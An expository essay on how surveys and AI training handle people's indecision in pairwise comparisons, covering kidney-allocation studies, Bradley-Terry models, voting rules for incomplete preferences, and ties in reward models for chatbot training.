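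Flanigan and Si illustrate this with two recipients, a and b, and two equally useful goods. A rule decides who gets each good, so there are four possible rules. The egalitarian utility of a rule depends on how much the worse-off recipient gets. Suppose a is the person's relative, and the person puts a weight of 0.9 on egalitarian utility and 0.1 on family.

| Good 1 goes to | Good 2 goes to | Egalitarian utility | Family utility | Weighted sum |
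|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| a | b | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| b | a | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| b | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A survey asks a person whether a or b should get good 1, without specifying who gets good 2. The egalitarian aim favours a by 1 if b is getting good 2, and favours b by 1 if a is getting it, so the person has to combine these possibilities. Averaging them gives zero. Flanigan and Si prove that any other formula that treats all the possible rules alike also gives a and b equal egalitarian evidence, which cancels out when the thresholds are zero.

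That leaves the family priority, which favours a by 0.05 on both questions. A standard model fits the answers perfectly with family alone and recommends giving both goods to a. This rule has a weighted sum of 0.10, compared with 0.95 for sharing the goods, so the person loses 0.85. The worst possible rule, which gives everything to b, would lose 0.95. (The paper's main text has a slightly lower figure for the worst rule, but the formula in its appendix matches the utilities.)

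Asking more questions would not help. Somebody who cared only about family would have a gap of 0.5 instead of 0.05, but the gap can only be measured relative to the noise in the person's answers. The fitted model would therefore describe this committed egalitarian as a person who cares only about relatives and whose answers are ten times as noisy. Flanigan and Si prove that when the evidence for a priority cancels out exactly, any weight from 0 up to, but not including, 1 fits equally well, so even a researcher who knew about the egalitarian aim could not learn its weight from such comparisons.

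Cancellation is exact only if the example is symmetrical, like this one, and people give equal weight to everything the rule might do elsewhere. Real respondents may bring their own assumptions. Someone who believes that people like b usually lose out would choose b, and someone who answers both questions in a row might give one good to each recipient. The egalitarian aim would then affect the answers, but in a way that depends on beliefs the survey didn't measure.

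An "undecided" answer might also reveal the aim. Flanigan and Si analyse the two problems separately, but their formulas allow this inference for a person who considers the best case for each side instead of averaging. This person has egalitarian evidence of 0.9 for both a and b, which is a severe conflict.

### A slight preference that becomes an absolute one

A standard model can lead to the wrong conclusion when the evidence doesn't cancel exactly. Suppose the person wants 60% of the goods to go to a and 40% to b. A rule's utility is −2(p − 0.6)², where p is a's share. If there are two goods, giving one to each recipient has a utility of −0.02, giving both to a has a utility of −0.32, and giving both to b has a utility of −0.72.

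Giving good 1 to a is better by 0.70 if b is getting good 2, but giving it to b is better by 0.30 if a is getting good 2. On average, giving it to a is better by 0.20, so the person tends to choose a, and does the same when asked about good 2. A standard model again fits the answers perfectly and gives everything to a, though the person wanted something close to an even split.

Unlike in the egalitarian example, the answers here carry information about the person's aim. A program designed on the assumption that the person was aiming for certain shares could interpret a slight lead for a on both questions as the answers such a person would give, and could recommend one good each. In other examples these aims produce cycles, which no model with a single score per option can fit, however much data it has. Such aims may cause some of the inconsistency that researchers attribute to error.

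Equal treatment has the same structure. If two patients differ only in the group they belong to, a rule that treats them equally must choose both of them over any given third patient, or neither. One comparison can't show whether a rule does this, because that also depends on what the rule chooses in the matching comparison. This is a more general version of the problem that Bigman and Gray found with self-driving cars.

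Asking respondents to compare whole policies, as in the COVID-19 and heart-transplant surveys, avoids the problem because they can see how each policy spreads benefits before they choose.

### Signs of indecision in the interviews

To find out whether people experience conflict when they answer such questions, Flanigan and Si went back to the transcripts of the 20 interviews about kidney patients. They coded all 60 comparisons, three per interview, by hand and separately with a language model (Claude Opus 4.6), for five signs of indecision:

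- saying that the choice was hard
- self-correction
- going back and forth between the patients
- long hedging before an answer
- discomfort at having to choose.

They found at least one sign of indecision in 18 of the 20 interviews, and in eight of those the signs appeared in two or all three comparisons. So between 26 and 34 of the 60 comparisons, or about half, contained a sign. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," when comparing a patient with a dependent and ten years to gain against a patient with no dependents and 20 years to gain.

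Keswani and colleagues, who conducted the interviews, had counted only six people who expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence. The new criteria are much broader. "Probably" and "I guess" count as hedging, and weighing both patients aloud counts as going back and forth, even if the person then reaches a firm decision. The interviewers had also asked people to explain their reasoning, which invites this kind of talk. The figure of 18 is therefore better evidence that people deliberate over these choices than that they can't make them. Statements of discomfort are closer to conflict as the model defines it, but none of the five signs distinguishes conflict from indifference.

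### Forced answers from undecided people

If people are sometimes undecided but must choose anyway, the damage depends on how they choose. Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with five priorities each, where each priority favoured higher values of a different feature. Every case had five candidates with random features. A program used active learning to choose the questions, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers, and continued until its weight estimates settled.

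The simulated people had thresholds of 0.25. When they had a clear preference, they answered as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. When they were indifferent or in conflict, they followed one of three habits: tossing a coin, going by the most important priority that separated the two candidates, or choosing the candidate most like themselves.

The researchers measured the error by adding up the differences between the estimated and true weights. This sum can be at most 2, because each set of weights adds up to 1. The three habits produced errors of 14% to 24% of that maximum, which means the program put 14% to 24% of the total weight on the wrong features. The error was negligible when people resolved their indecision exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

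The next table shows how much worse the program's choices were as a result. The average loss is a share of the typical difference between the best and worst candidates in a case. The worst-case loss comes from the possible case the program would get most wrong.

| What undecided people did | Average loss | Worst-case loss | Bias in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% | No consistent direction |
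| Went by their top priority | 1.1% | 17% | Too much on the top feature in 38 of 40 runs |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% | Towards their own features in 35 of 40 runs |

The average losses are small because most choices aren't close. If one candidate is clearly better, a program with somewhat inaccurate weights will still select it. Anyone who only wants a program to choose well on average could take these results as a defence of forced choices.

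To see how the worst case can be so much worse, suppose a person's true weights on two features are 0.6 and 0.4, and the program estimates 0.75 and 0.25. The estimate puts 15% of the weight on the wrong feature. Candidate X is better than candidate Y by 1 on the second feature and worse by slightly more than one third on the first. With the true weights, X is better by about 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. With the estimated weights, Y scores slightly higher, so the program chooses Y even though X is better by about a fifth of the largest possible difference. How often such pairs arise depends on the real candidates, whose features won't be spread as evenly as in the simulations.

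These losses also depend on using a weighted sum of the person's priorities, which settles every conflict between them. Flanigan and Si use the sum for convenience and do not claim that people most prefer the rule with the highest sum. If someone has no settled way to weigh their mother against 1,000 strangers, it isn't clear that sparing either would be a mistake, but the calculation counts one choice as a small loss. Part of the worst-case figures may therefore come from choices that the person would have found impossible to make.

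### Learning from admitted indecision

Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people say that they were undecided. They compared three ways of learning from up to 100 questions. In the first, the program used every answer, including the undecided ones. In the second, it dropped the undecided answers and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the rest. In the third, people always chose, exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, which is the best case for forced choices.

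| | Thresholds | Undecided answers used | Ideal forced answers | Undecided answers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss after 25 questions | 0.4 | 0.03% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Average loss after 25 questions | 0.6 | 0.03% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Weight error after 100 questions | 0.4 | 0.014 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

With thresholds of 0.4, the program had less than 1% of the weight on the wrong features after 100 questions when it used undecided answers, compared with 17% when it dropped them and 8% when it was given ideal forced answers. Using undecided answers, it got below 3% after about 25 questions, a realistic number to ask a volunteer. Ideal forced answers did better only when both thresholds were as high as 0.8, because people were then undecided so often that their answers carried little information.

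A single "undecided" answer worked almost as well as separate answers for indifference and conflict. The program also learned nearly as fast when it had to estimate the thresholds along with the weights as when it was given the thresholds in advance.

If the program drops undecided answers to avoid misreading them, it often loses the comparisons where two priorities nearly balance, which best show how a person trades one off against the other. This leaves mainly lopsided comparisons, and Flanigan and Si warn that the program may never reach the right weights. The program also wastes questions, because it uses a model in which everyone can choose to pick informative comparisons. As the thresholds rise, more of the people it asks reply that they are undecided.

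### Why an undecided answer is informative

Suppose a respondent puts weight w on survival and 1 − w on fairness, both thresholds are 0.4, and two policies differ only in that one is 0.8 better on survival. If forced to choose, anyone who cares about survival will tend to pick that policy, so the choice reveals little about how much they care. The total strength of the evidence is 0.8w, so the respondent is indifferent only if w is below 0.5. Letting respondents report indifference therefore makes the question more informative about w.

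The program can then change the size of the difference to split the remaining range. If w is above 0.5, a difference of 0.53 on survival shows whether w is above or below 0.75. If w is below 0.5, the program can ask about fairness instead. Seven accurate answers of this kind would determine w to within one percentage point.

Conflict is informative in a similar way. If one policy is 0.8 better on survival and the other is 0.8 better on fairness, the respondent is in conflict when w is between 0.3 and 0.7. Ignoring random error, an answer of "undecided" rules out 60% of the possible weights, and choosing either policy rules out 70%. If respondents have to choose a policy, their answer rules out half. The program doesn't have to treat "undecided" as "equal", and doing so would wrongly exclude a respondent whose w is 0.65.

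### What the simulations take for granted

These gains come from simulated people who answer according to the program's model. They make random errors when the evidence is near the boundary between conflict and a preference, but Flanigan and Si add no error at the boundary of indifference. If the threshold is 0.4, a simulated person always reports indifference when their total evidence is 0.39 and never does when it is 0.41.

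This could account for much of the advantage over forced answers, which are always noisy. The quick search in the example above works only because each answer is accurate, but real people would sometimes call the same difference trivial one day and decisive the next. Flanigan and Si also tried a program that had to learn the shape of the noise. It did just as well with undecided answers, but this test kept the boundary of indifference exact. In some of their 25 combinations of thresholds, the strength threshold is zero, so nobody is ever indifferent. Those combinations better show what conflict alone contributes, but the figures quoted above all come from settings where both thresholds are well above zero.

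Active questioning may also have helped. The program aimed for a mix of questions that people could and could not settle, and Flanigan and Si caution that undecided answers might be rarer or less useful in a survey with random questions.

They also worry that real people may say "undecided" to avoid the effort of deciding. If a respondent with a w of 0.9 does this when comparing survival with fairness, the program infers that w is between 0.3 and 0.7 and selects its next questions accordingly. An undecided answer provides so much information that a false one can do more harm than a careless forced choice. People who flip a coin because they think it fair, or because they don't want to play God, would cause the same error. If they declined every question, the program could at least infer very high thresholds, but that inference wouldn't work for people who decline only when the description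 is long or the patients are sympathetic.

The simulations make a good case for an experiment. Researchers could let one group answer "undecided" and make another group choose, fit each group's models to the same number of questions, and compare how well the models predict clear preferences in new cases. Until then, the size of the gain for real people is unknown. The case against dropping undecided answers is stronger because it depends less on the exact form of the noise. Those answers are not missing at random, whatever people's reasons for giving them.

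### Asking people for their priorities

Adding a third answer to each comparison cannot capture an aim that a single case does not reveal. Flanigan and Si therefore suggest asking people directly what they want from a decision rule, an approach they call priority-aware learning. They have outlined it but have not built or tested it.

A program would first prompt the person to describe how the rule should and should not behave, and turn the description into utility functions. It would then show pairwise comparisons and request the reasons for each answer. If the person brought up a new priority, the program would add it to the list and reinterpret the earlier answers. Given the priorities, each answer limits their possible weights, as in the survival and fairness example. The person could inspect and correct the result because it would consist of considerations they had named.

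Researchers use comparisons because people find it hard to state their principles. Under the proposal, people still have to name what matters to them, though not how much it matters. They may leave things out, or name considerations that play no part in their choices, as some people in the repeated kidney surveys apparently did. Comparisons can correct for the second mistake, because a priority that a person names but never acts on would get a small weight. A priority that a person never mentions is a bigger problem, though Flanigan and Si think it reasonable to expect people to mention the most important ones first.

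Translating words into formulas is also risky. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that a rule should save the larger group as often as it can, or that a rule is unacceptable if it ever fails to. Flanigan and Si suggest the program keep several interpretations open and ask for more detail when the difference between them would affect a decision. They argue that an approximate version of what a person cares about may still be more faithful to that person's values than an exact version of something simpler.

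When the evidence for some aims cancels in single cases, comparing those cases can't reveal the aims' weights, even with a perfect list of priorities. The program would need to ask other questions, such as whether the person would prefer a rule that gives both goods to a relative or one that gives one good to each recipient. The committed egalitarian in the example could answer that immediately.

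## Counting undecided answers in a collective decision

A hospital that consults many people has to turn their answers into one decision, even if some of them could not decide. McElfresh and colleagues give an invented example in which sixteen people have to choose between options X and Y, and X wins by 10 votes to 6. When people can also say that they are undecided, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people are undecided, so the winner depends on how the hospital treats the undecided answers.

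| Treatment of the undecided answers | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 4 | 5 | Y |
| Count each as half a vote for X and half for Y | 7.5 | 8.5 | Y |
| Assign them as the forced vote implies | 10 | 6 | X |

The last row is based on the assumptions that the same people answered both surveys and that the nine who chose an option freely would choose the same one when forced to. Under these assumptions, six of the seven undecided people picked X in the forced vote and one picked Y.

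Each treatment relies on a guess about why people are undecided. As in the coin-flip experiment, discarding the answers assumes that the undecided people would have divided like everyone else, and counting half for each option assumes that they find the options equal. Discarding is also reasonable if those people are leaving the decision to others, like the voter in another example by McElfresh and colleagues who feels unqualified to choose a president. Using the forced vote to assign the answers suits people who have a preference but would rather not act on it. It goes wrong if six people picked X only because they had to pick something and X was the younger patient.

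With two options, discarding undecided answers and halving them always produce the same winner, because halving adds the same amount to both sides. Only the size of the lead differs. Y has 56% of the vote if undecided answers are discarded and 53% if they are halved, which matters if the rules require a two-thirds majority or if a researcher fits a model to the shares. Trusting the forced answers, however, can change the winner.

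McElfresh and colleagues conclude from their coin-flip experiment that nobody can pick the right winner by counting votes unless they know what the indecision means. That is true of the hypothetical vote, but it overstates the problem in their data. On 11 of the 15 pairs of kidney patients, more than half of the participants who had the option to flip a coin chose the same patient outright. That patient would have won even if everyone who flipped had preferred the other one.

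### Possible and necessary winners

In 2005 the computer scientists Konczak and Lang introduced the terms "possible winner" and "necessary winner" for elections with incomplete preferences. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) defines a possible winner as an option that would win under at least one way of completing everyone's preferences, and a necessary winner as one that would win under all of them.

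If k of the seven undecided people came to prefer X and the rest Y, X would have 4 + k votes and Y would have 12 − k. X wins if k is at least 5, Y wins if k is at most 3, and they tie at 8 votes each if k is 4. Both options are therefore possible winners, and neither is a necessary winner. With two options, one is a necessary winner only if it already has votes from more than half of all the people, counting the undecided in the total.

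Lu mentions a proposal to go further and count the completions in which each option wins. The seven people could decide in 128 ways. Y wins in 64 of these, X wins in 29, and 35 are ties. This count favours Y, but it isn't neutral, because it treats all the completions as equally likely, which is the same as assuming that each undecided person would toss a coin.

### The smallest possible mistake

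Lu objects to these concepts mainly because they often don't identify which option to choose. A necessary winner may not exist, and a long list of possible winners doesn't show which of them would be a good choice. He instead proposes minimax regret, which calculates how far each option's score could fall short of the true winner's under the least favourable completion, then selects the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall.

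If the hospital chooses X, the worst case is that all seven undecided people prefer Y, which would then have 12 votes to X's 4, a shortfall of 8. If the hospital chooses Y, X could have as many as 11 votes to Y's 5, a shortfall of 6. Minimax regret therefore selects Y. With two options, it always selects the one with more declared votes. Discarding the undecided answers gives the same result, but minimax regret requires no assumption about how the undecided people would divide.

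The method gives more surprising results when there are more options. The next table shows a small version of an example by Lu. Five people consider five patients, and each person's top two patients get a point.

| People | What they have decided |
|---|---|
| 1 | A first, B second |
| 1 | C first, B second |
| 3 | A above D above B, and C above E |

The last three people have not decided how A, D and B compare with C and E. B gets exactly 2 points, because all three rank A and D ahead of it. Each of the three must put A or C first, so at least one of those two patients will end up with 3 points or more. Neither can have more than 4, so choosing B would fall short by at most 2. Choosing A could fall short by 3, because if all three people put C and E on top, C would have 4 points and A would have 1. Choosing C could also fall short by 3, if all three put A and D on top. Minimax regret therefore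 selects B, even though B cannot win the vote.

Lu does not consider this a problem, since B is a compromise that protects against a bad mistake. Someone who thinks the hospital should do what people would have voted for may disagree. The shortfall is also measured only in points under the chosen voting rule, so the hospital cannot tell from a shortfall of 3 points how many years of life might be lost.

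When there are many options, the minimax-regret choice is easier to compute than the possible winners. Under Borda count, which the food-donation service used to choose among hundreds of organisations, testing whether an option is a possible winner is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Lu's algorithm finds the minimax-regret choice in polynomial time by comparing the options two at a time.

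### When there is no hidden preference

Completing someone's preferences makes sense only if the missing preferences exist. In *Computing possible and necessary winners from incomplete partially-ordered preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues distinguish preferences that are incomplete because the system is still asking questions from those that contain incomparability, for instance because the person is pursuing several aims. Lu says his method is for missing information, not incomparability. If the seven undecided people have no settled way to compare X with Y, none of the 128 completions describes what they think.

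Pini, Rossi and colleagues study voting rules for people who find some options incomparable in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*. Under their version of majority rule, X beats Y only if the people who prefer X outnumber everyone else, including those who find the two incomparable. If 4 people prefer X, 5 prefer Y and 7 find them incomparable, neither option wins, because even Y's 5 votes do not exceed 4 + 7. With two options, the winner under this rule is also a necessary winner, meaning it would win whatever the undecided people preferred. A hospital that requires more than half of all the people to choose an option therefore does not need to know whether the undecided ones have a hidden preference.

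Rankings of three or more options raise a harder problem, which Kenneth Arrow identified for complete preferences. He considered voting rules that turn people's rankings into a collective ranking and meet two conditions. Unanimity requires the collective ranking to put A above B if everyone prefers A to B. Independence requires the collective ranking of A and B to depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow's theorem shows that the only rules meeting both conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

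If the collective result can leave some pairs incomparable, a rule can meet both conditions without a dictator. The Pareto rule does this by putting A above B if everybody prefers A, and otherwise leaving the two incomparable. But a single dissenter is enough to leave a pair undecided, so the rule will decide almost nothing on a controversial question. Each person is what Pini and colleagues call a weak dictator, meaning that if they prefer A to B, the result never puts B above A.

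They prove that if there are at least three options and the result always has a clear top or a clear bottom, any rule that meets the two conditions must have a weak dictator. A clear top is one best option, or several that tie for best. A hospital with one kidney needs a clear top to know who should get it. Endriss and Grandi (2016) show in *Graph Aggregation* that if the result may be as incomplete as the preferences that go into it, the only rules that meet a slightly different set of conditions are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, a fixed group decides, and the result ranks one option at least as high as another only if every member of the group does. The Pareto rule is the oligarchy that includes everybody.

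Letting people be undecided does not avoid Arrow's theorem. Borda count does, by giving up independence, since the points for A and B depend on where people place the other options. But indecision can help majority rule, where the usual problem is that majorities can form a cycle. If more than half of the people prefer A to B and more than half prefer B to C, at least one person must hold both preferences and so rank all three options. When nobody ranks three options in order, no cycle can occur. However, indecision also means that fewer options will win a majority against even one other option.

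Designers of surveys with many comparisons must also decide how much weight to give people who often decline to answer. Someone who decides 10 of 40 pairs has less total influence than someone who decides all 40, unless each of the first person's answers counts for more. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight* that if a rule satisfies a restricted form of majority voting, a person's weight cannot depend on how many pairs they rank.

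### Predicting the next answer from a group

McElfresh and colleagues took a statistical approach to group decisions. They fitted models to many people's answers at once and tested how well each model predicted the next answer of a random member of the group. In one test, the group was 20 "representatives", such as a panel of medical experts. The models learned from half of each representative's answers and predicted the other half. The other test was more like an opinion poll. The models learned from half of the answers of 100 people, then predicted the rest of their answers and all the answers of everyone else in the study.

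The group models included the five models of indecision, each with a single set of weights for everyone, and three mixtures. Two mixtures each combined a pair of models with different weights. The third used a separate model fitted to each person and made each prediction with one of those models, drawn at random. The table shows the average log-likelihood per test answer.

| Model | 20 representatives, could flip | 20 representatives, had to choose | Population, could flip | Population, had to choose |
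|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | −0.90 | −0.48 | −0.87 | −0.53 |
| Max-δ | −0.90 | −0.46 | −0.95 | −0.52 |
| Min-U | −0.95 | −0.54 | −0.99 | −0.57 |
| Max-U | −0.86 | −0.54 | −0.94 | −0.57 |
| Dom | −1.07 | −0.58 | −1.06 | −0.60 |
| Two models of any kind | −0.86 | −0.47 | −0.88 | −0.52 |
| Two Min-δ models | −0.88 | −0.47 | −0.88 | −0.52 |
| One model per person | −0.90 | −0.51 | −0.94 | −0.56 |
| Standard logit | −0.88 | −0.54 | −0.94 | −0.56 |
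| Neural network | −1.55 | −0.85 | −0.77 | −0.51 |

The neural network was the worst model for the representatives, where it had only 400 answers to learn from, and the best for the population, where it had 2,000. Its score of −0.77 means that it typically assigned a probability of 46% to the answer a person gave, compared with 33% for guessing among three answers.

McElfresh and colleagues' table does not support their claim that the mixtures predict the population better than single models of indecision. When people could flip a coin, a single Min-δ model scored −0.87 and both two-model mixtures scored −0.88. When people had to choose, the mixtures only matched Max-δ. The poor result for one model per person may also be due more to the fitting than to the idea, because the researchers tried only 500 or 1,000 combinations of values for each person's model, compared with 5,000 for each single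 group model and 100,000 for each pair.

More accurate predictions cannot settle who should get the kidney, because two models can predict people's answers perfectly and still lead to different recommendations. In the vote on X and Y, a perfect model of the survey with three answers would predict X with probability 25%, Y with 31% and "undecided" with 44%. The most likely answer is "undecided", which does not identify a recipient. If the hospital ignores that answer, the recommendation is Y. A perfect model of the forced vote would predict X with probability 62.5%, so the recommendation would be X.

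Comparing log-likelihoods cannot resolve this either. These two perfect models would score −1.07 and −0.66, hardly better than guessing (−1.10 and −0.69), because the people are so divided. McElfresh and colleagues ask what the best outcome would be for a group of undecided people, but leave the question for future work.

### Drawing lots

The simplest response to widespread indecision is a lottery, which is what people chose in the kidney survey when they answered "flip a coin". If the seven undecided people in the invented vote also think a lottery is the fair outcome, the coin is the most popular of the three answers.

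The coin also does well in head-to-head votes. People who want X should prefer a coin flip to a certain win for Y, because it gives X a chance. If the seven really want a lottery, the coin beats Y by 11 votes to 5 and X by 12 to 4. The same reasoning favours a lottery whenever neither patient has majority support. In the coin-flip experiment, that would have meant a lottery on three of the 15 pairs and an exact tie on a fourth.

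This argument fails if the seven are indifferent, because they would abstain from a vote between the coin and Y, and Y would win 5 to 4. It is also weak if they chose the coin to avoid responsibility, since any other way of taking the decision out of their hands would have done as well. Finally, a fair coin gives no weight to any leanings that undecided people have, such as those towards the majority patient in the kidney experiment, so a lottery will often give the kidney to someone whom most people would have ranked second. The loss is small when patients differ by one drink a week but large when they differ by 20 years of life.

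### Keeping a default

The hospital could instead follow its existing rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever has waited longer, unless more than half of the people choose otherwise. Patients would know the rule in advance, and identical cases would end the same way, which a lottery cannot guarantee. Of these options, a car could use only a default or a lottery in an emergency.

But a default turns every undecided answer into support for the existing rule. If that rule favours X, X gets the kidney with 4 votes out of 16, even though more people chose Y. This is hard to justify unless there is another reason to follow the rule, such as the public process that produced it. Existing rules can also be bad, as the current US policy for allocating hearts seemed to be in simulations by Zilberstein and colleagues.

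### Asking more questions

If people are undecided because they lack information or have not thought for long enough, the obvious remedy is to ask them again. Pini and colleagues note in their paper on possible winners that a system can stop asking when every possible winner is also a necessary winner, and that it can ignore comparisons with options that can no longer win. In the invented vote, as few as four more answers could decide the result if they all favored Y. Lu's method can stop even earlier, once the worst possible shortfall is small enough to accept.

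However, if a system keeps asking and never accepts "undecided", most people will eventually choose, so the longer survey would still force them to vote. Further questions are useful when they offer something new, such as the patient's prognosis, a chance to give reasons, or a comparison of whole policies. They also take time, which a hospital could have while it writes its policy but not when an organ arrives.

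### Passing the case to a person

Some undecided people want somebody else to decide. Referring the case to a doctor or a committee is closer to what they asked for than any way of counting their answers. A doctor can consider facts that the survey left out, explain the decision to the patients, and be held accountable for it. McElfresh and colleagues say that medical experts and policymakers, not their survey, should settle the ethical questions of organ allocation.

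The doctor may find the choice just as hard, though, and fall back on a habit without telling anyone. Referral also lets one person's values decide the cases on which the public is most divided, which may bring back the opaque decisions that researchers hoped to replace. Referral would be easier to defend if the hospital published its reasons and checked whether similar patients got similar treatment. A doctor could also decide to draw lots, but someone would at least have judged the patients' claims too evenly matched for a better method.

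Each response suits a different kind of indecision, so a survey should not record every kind as the same answer. It could offer "either patient is fine", "draw lots", "a doctor should decide" and "I need to know more" as separate choices. If five of the seven undecided people said either patient was fine and two asked for a lottery, the hospital could reasonably give the kidney to the patient with more votes. If all seven asked for a lottery, the hospital would have a good reason to hold one.

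## Comparisons and indecision in language models

Chatbot developers use the same method as the kidney surveys. A rater sees two replies to a prompt and picks the better one, and the developers fit a Bradley-Terry model to many such choices. Some prompts raise moral questions on which raters disagree or cannot decide, so the assumption that people can always choose affects what chatbots say.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

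*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots, into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples of the task. The model then writes pairs of replies, raters compare them, and the developers fit a "reward model" to the raters' judgments. Finally, the developers train the language model to give replies that the reward model scores highly.

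The reward model is itself a language model, so nobody has to list the features of a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that developers often add a small final layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number. This number, the reward, serves as the utility. The predicted chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends on the difference between their rewards, just as the predicted choice between two kidney patients depended on the difference between their utilities.

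The last phase magnifies these gaps. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β controls how strongly training favors replies with higher rewards. Suppose two replies are equally likely at first and raters prefer one of them 60% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 0.4. With β at 10, which corresponds to the setting in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot will choose the preferred reply about 98% of the time when it gives one of the two.

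### When two replies are about the same

Liu and colleagues write that conventional datasets do not allow ties, so raters must pick a reply even if they see no difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists "no ties" first among the limitations of the Bradley-Terry reward model. But in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) describe raters who can indicate indifference, and report that many datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak.

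When raters answer "about the same", a developer can drop those answers, count them as half a win for each reply, or fit a model that allows ties, such as the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model. Liu and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper model. They assume that raters who see a tie but have to choose anyway pick at random.

Under these assumptions, forced answers make every reward gap look smaller than it is, though within any single pair the better reply still gets the higher estimated reward. The parameter θ controls how common ties are. When θ is 5, a true gap of 1 looks like 0.58 and a true gap of 4 looks like 3.08. The shortfall is never more than log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.96 for θ = 5. With three or more replies, the shrunken gaps are no longer additive, so a single set of rewards can only approximate them.

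Liu and colleagues devised a correction for datasets without ties and tested it on Anthropic's collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For a very small model, the correction raised accuracy at predicting raters' choices from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained without it in 55.8% of decided comparisons with the language model Llama 3 as judge, and in 53.7% with Qwen2.

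These gains may not come from describing ties correctly. The correction changes the size of a gap but not its sign, and accuracy depends only on the sign. The correction may instead have helped a small model learn more from a single pass through the data.

For a direct test, Liu and colleagues needed comparisons labelled as ties. They could not afford to collect these from people, so they used the two judges instead. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 (about 0.5%) as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553 (about 2%). Ties that rare would hardly affect training, so they built smaller datasets with a larger share of ties. The advantage of the model with ties grew with that share. When Llama 3 labelled the ties and Qwen2 judged the replies, the model with ties won more than half of the contests once ties made up over 20% of the data.

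The experiment shows that a developer can use ties, but it doesn't show how often human raters would report them. The two labellers' tie rates differed by a factor of four. The kidney experiments give a reason to doubt that raters pick at random when forced to choose, since people who would have flipped a coin between patients one drink apart overwhelmingly chose the patient who drank less.

### A hidden vote

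When raters disagree, fitting one reward to all their answers combines their preferences, as a vote does. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the voting rule is Borda count if the model can give each reply any reward and raters compare every pair many times. The rewards then rank the replies by how often each one wins against a randomly chosen rival.

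At the best fit, the model's average predicted win rate for each reply equals the reply's actual win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering the reply's reward would improve the fit. A reply with a higher reward also has a higher predicted chance of beating each rival, so the reply with the higher win rate must have the higher reward.

In the invented electorate from the Moral Machine discussion, the compromise C won the Borda count. If the options were replies to a moral question, C would get the highest reward, even though only 15% of raters ranked it first. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that Borda count can favour bland options over distinctive ones that people love or hate.

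Many developers show a comparison to several raters and keep only the majority's answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the hidden rule into Copeland's method, which counts only majority wins. A 51 to 49 split then counts the same as unanimous agreement.

Adding a paraphrase can also reverse a Borda count ranking, which is a problem for text because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, and we then add B2, a paraphrase of B that everyone finds very slightly worse. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each. B wins 40% against A and 100% against B2, for an average of 70%, so the reward model now ranks B above A.

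Letting raters say "about the same" would prevent the reversal in this example. If they all said this about B and B2, and each tie counted as half a win, B's average would be 45% and A would stay on top. When forced to choose, the raters all picked the same one, even though the difference was trivial. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions another remedy, reweighting the comparisons so that near-copies do not distort the result.

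With three or more replies, unlike with two, dropping ties and halving them can produce different winners. In another invented example, 100 raters compare each pair of replies:

| Pair | First reply wins | Second reply wins | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A or C | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| B or C | 55 | 45 | 0 |

If each tie counts as half a win, B has the highest average (52.5%, against 51.25% for A). If the developer drops the ties, the fitted rewards are 0.37 for A, 0.28 for B and 0 for C, so A comes first. Dropping the ties discards the answers of the 95 raters who saw no difference between A and C, so A's record of five wins and no losses looks like evidence of a large gap.

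### Overruling everyone

The link to Borda count assumes that each reply can have any reward. Real reward models must also score replies that no rater has seen, so they compute rewards from a reply's features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies how this affects the hidden vote when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

Ge and colleagues considered two conditions from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers one option to another, the resulting ranking places that option higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model has weights that could produce that ranking, then the model produces it. They prove that Bradley-Terry fitting and a wide family of similar methods can violate both conditions.

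The next table simplifies the example in their proof. Four replies differ in detail and caution. Seventy percent of raters score each reply by its detail plus twice its caution. The other 30% just want as little detail as possible.

| Reply | Detail | Caution | Score for the 70% | Score for the 30% | Rank by fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 270 | −90 | 1 |
| B | 50 | 90 | 230 | −50 | 2 |
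| C | 10 | 10 | 30 | −10 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 11 | 31 | −9 | 4 |

Everyone prefers D to C. But if all the raters compare every pair, the fitted model adds about 0.010 to a response's score for each point of detail and 0.003 for each point of caution. D has one point less detail and one point more caution than C, so it scores lower.

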